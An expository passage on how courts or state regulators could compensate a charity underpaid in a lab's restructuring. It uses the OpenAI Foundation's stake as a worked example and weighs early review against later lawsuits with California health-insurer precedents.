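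Suppose a court found that the charity had received $100 billion too little. If OpenAI Group is worth $1.25 trillion and the Foundation still owns 26% of it, its stake is worth $325 billion. Raising that to $425 billion would require a stake of 34%, which the company could provide by giving the Foundation new shares equal to about 12% of existing shares. This would fully compensate the charity, but recent buyers would bear part of the cost, while insiders who had already sold would keep their gains. To avoid this, the court would have to trace the money and recover it from each insider who sold.

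Officials can avoid most of these problems by acting before a deal closes. California's regulators made Health Net's managers raise their offer while the charity still owned the business, so nobody had to recover shares from later buyers. The state obtained more than $3 billion from Blue Cross after approving its restructuring, but Blue Cross still held most of WellPoint's shares and needed the state's cooperation.

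Early review has drawbacks too. A regulator may block a good deal or delay funding that a lab urgently needs, and it has to judge the price before anyone knows how the business will turn out. Later lawsuits can use better evidence, such as the emails and private financial records that emerged in Musk's case. The threat of a lawsuit can also deter an insider from proposing a bad deal, but only if he expects someone with standing to find out in time.

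Recovery is more practical for supply contracts. If a lab overpaid an executive's company for electricity, a court could order repayment and lower the price for the remaining years without disturbing anyone else's shares. Technology transfers, mergers and share exchanges are much harder to reverse, so officials with small staffs would do best to review those deals before they close.
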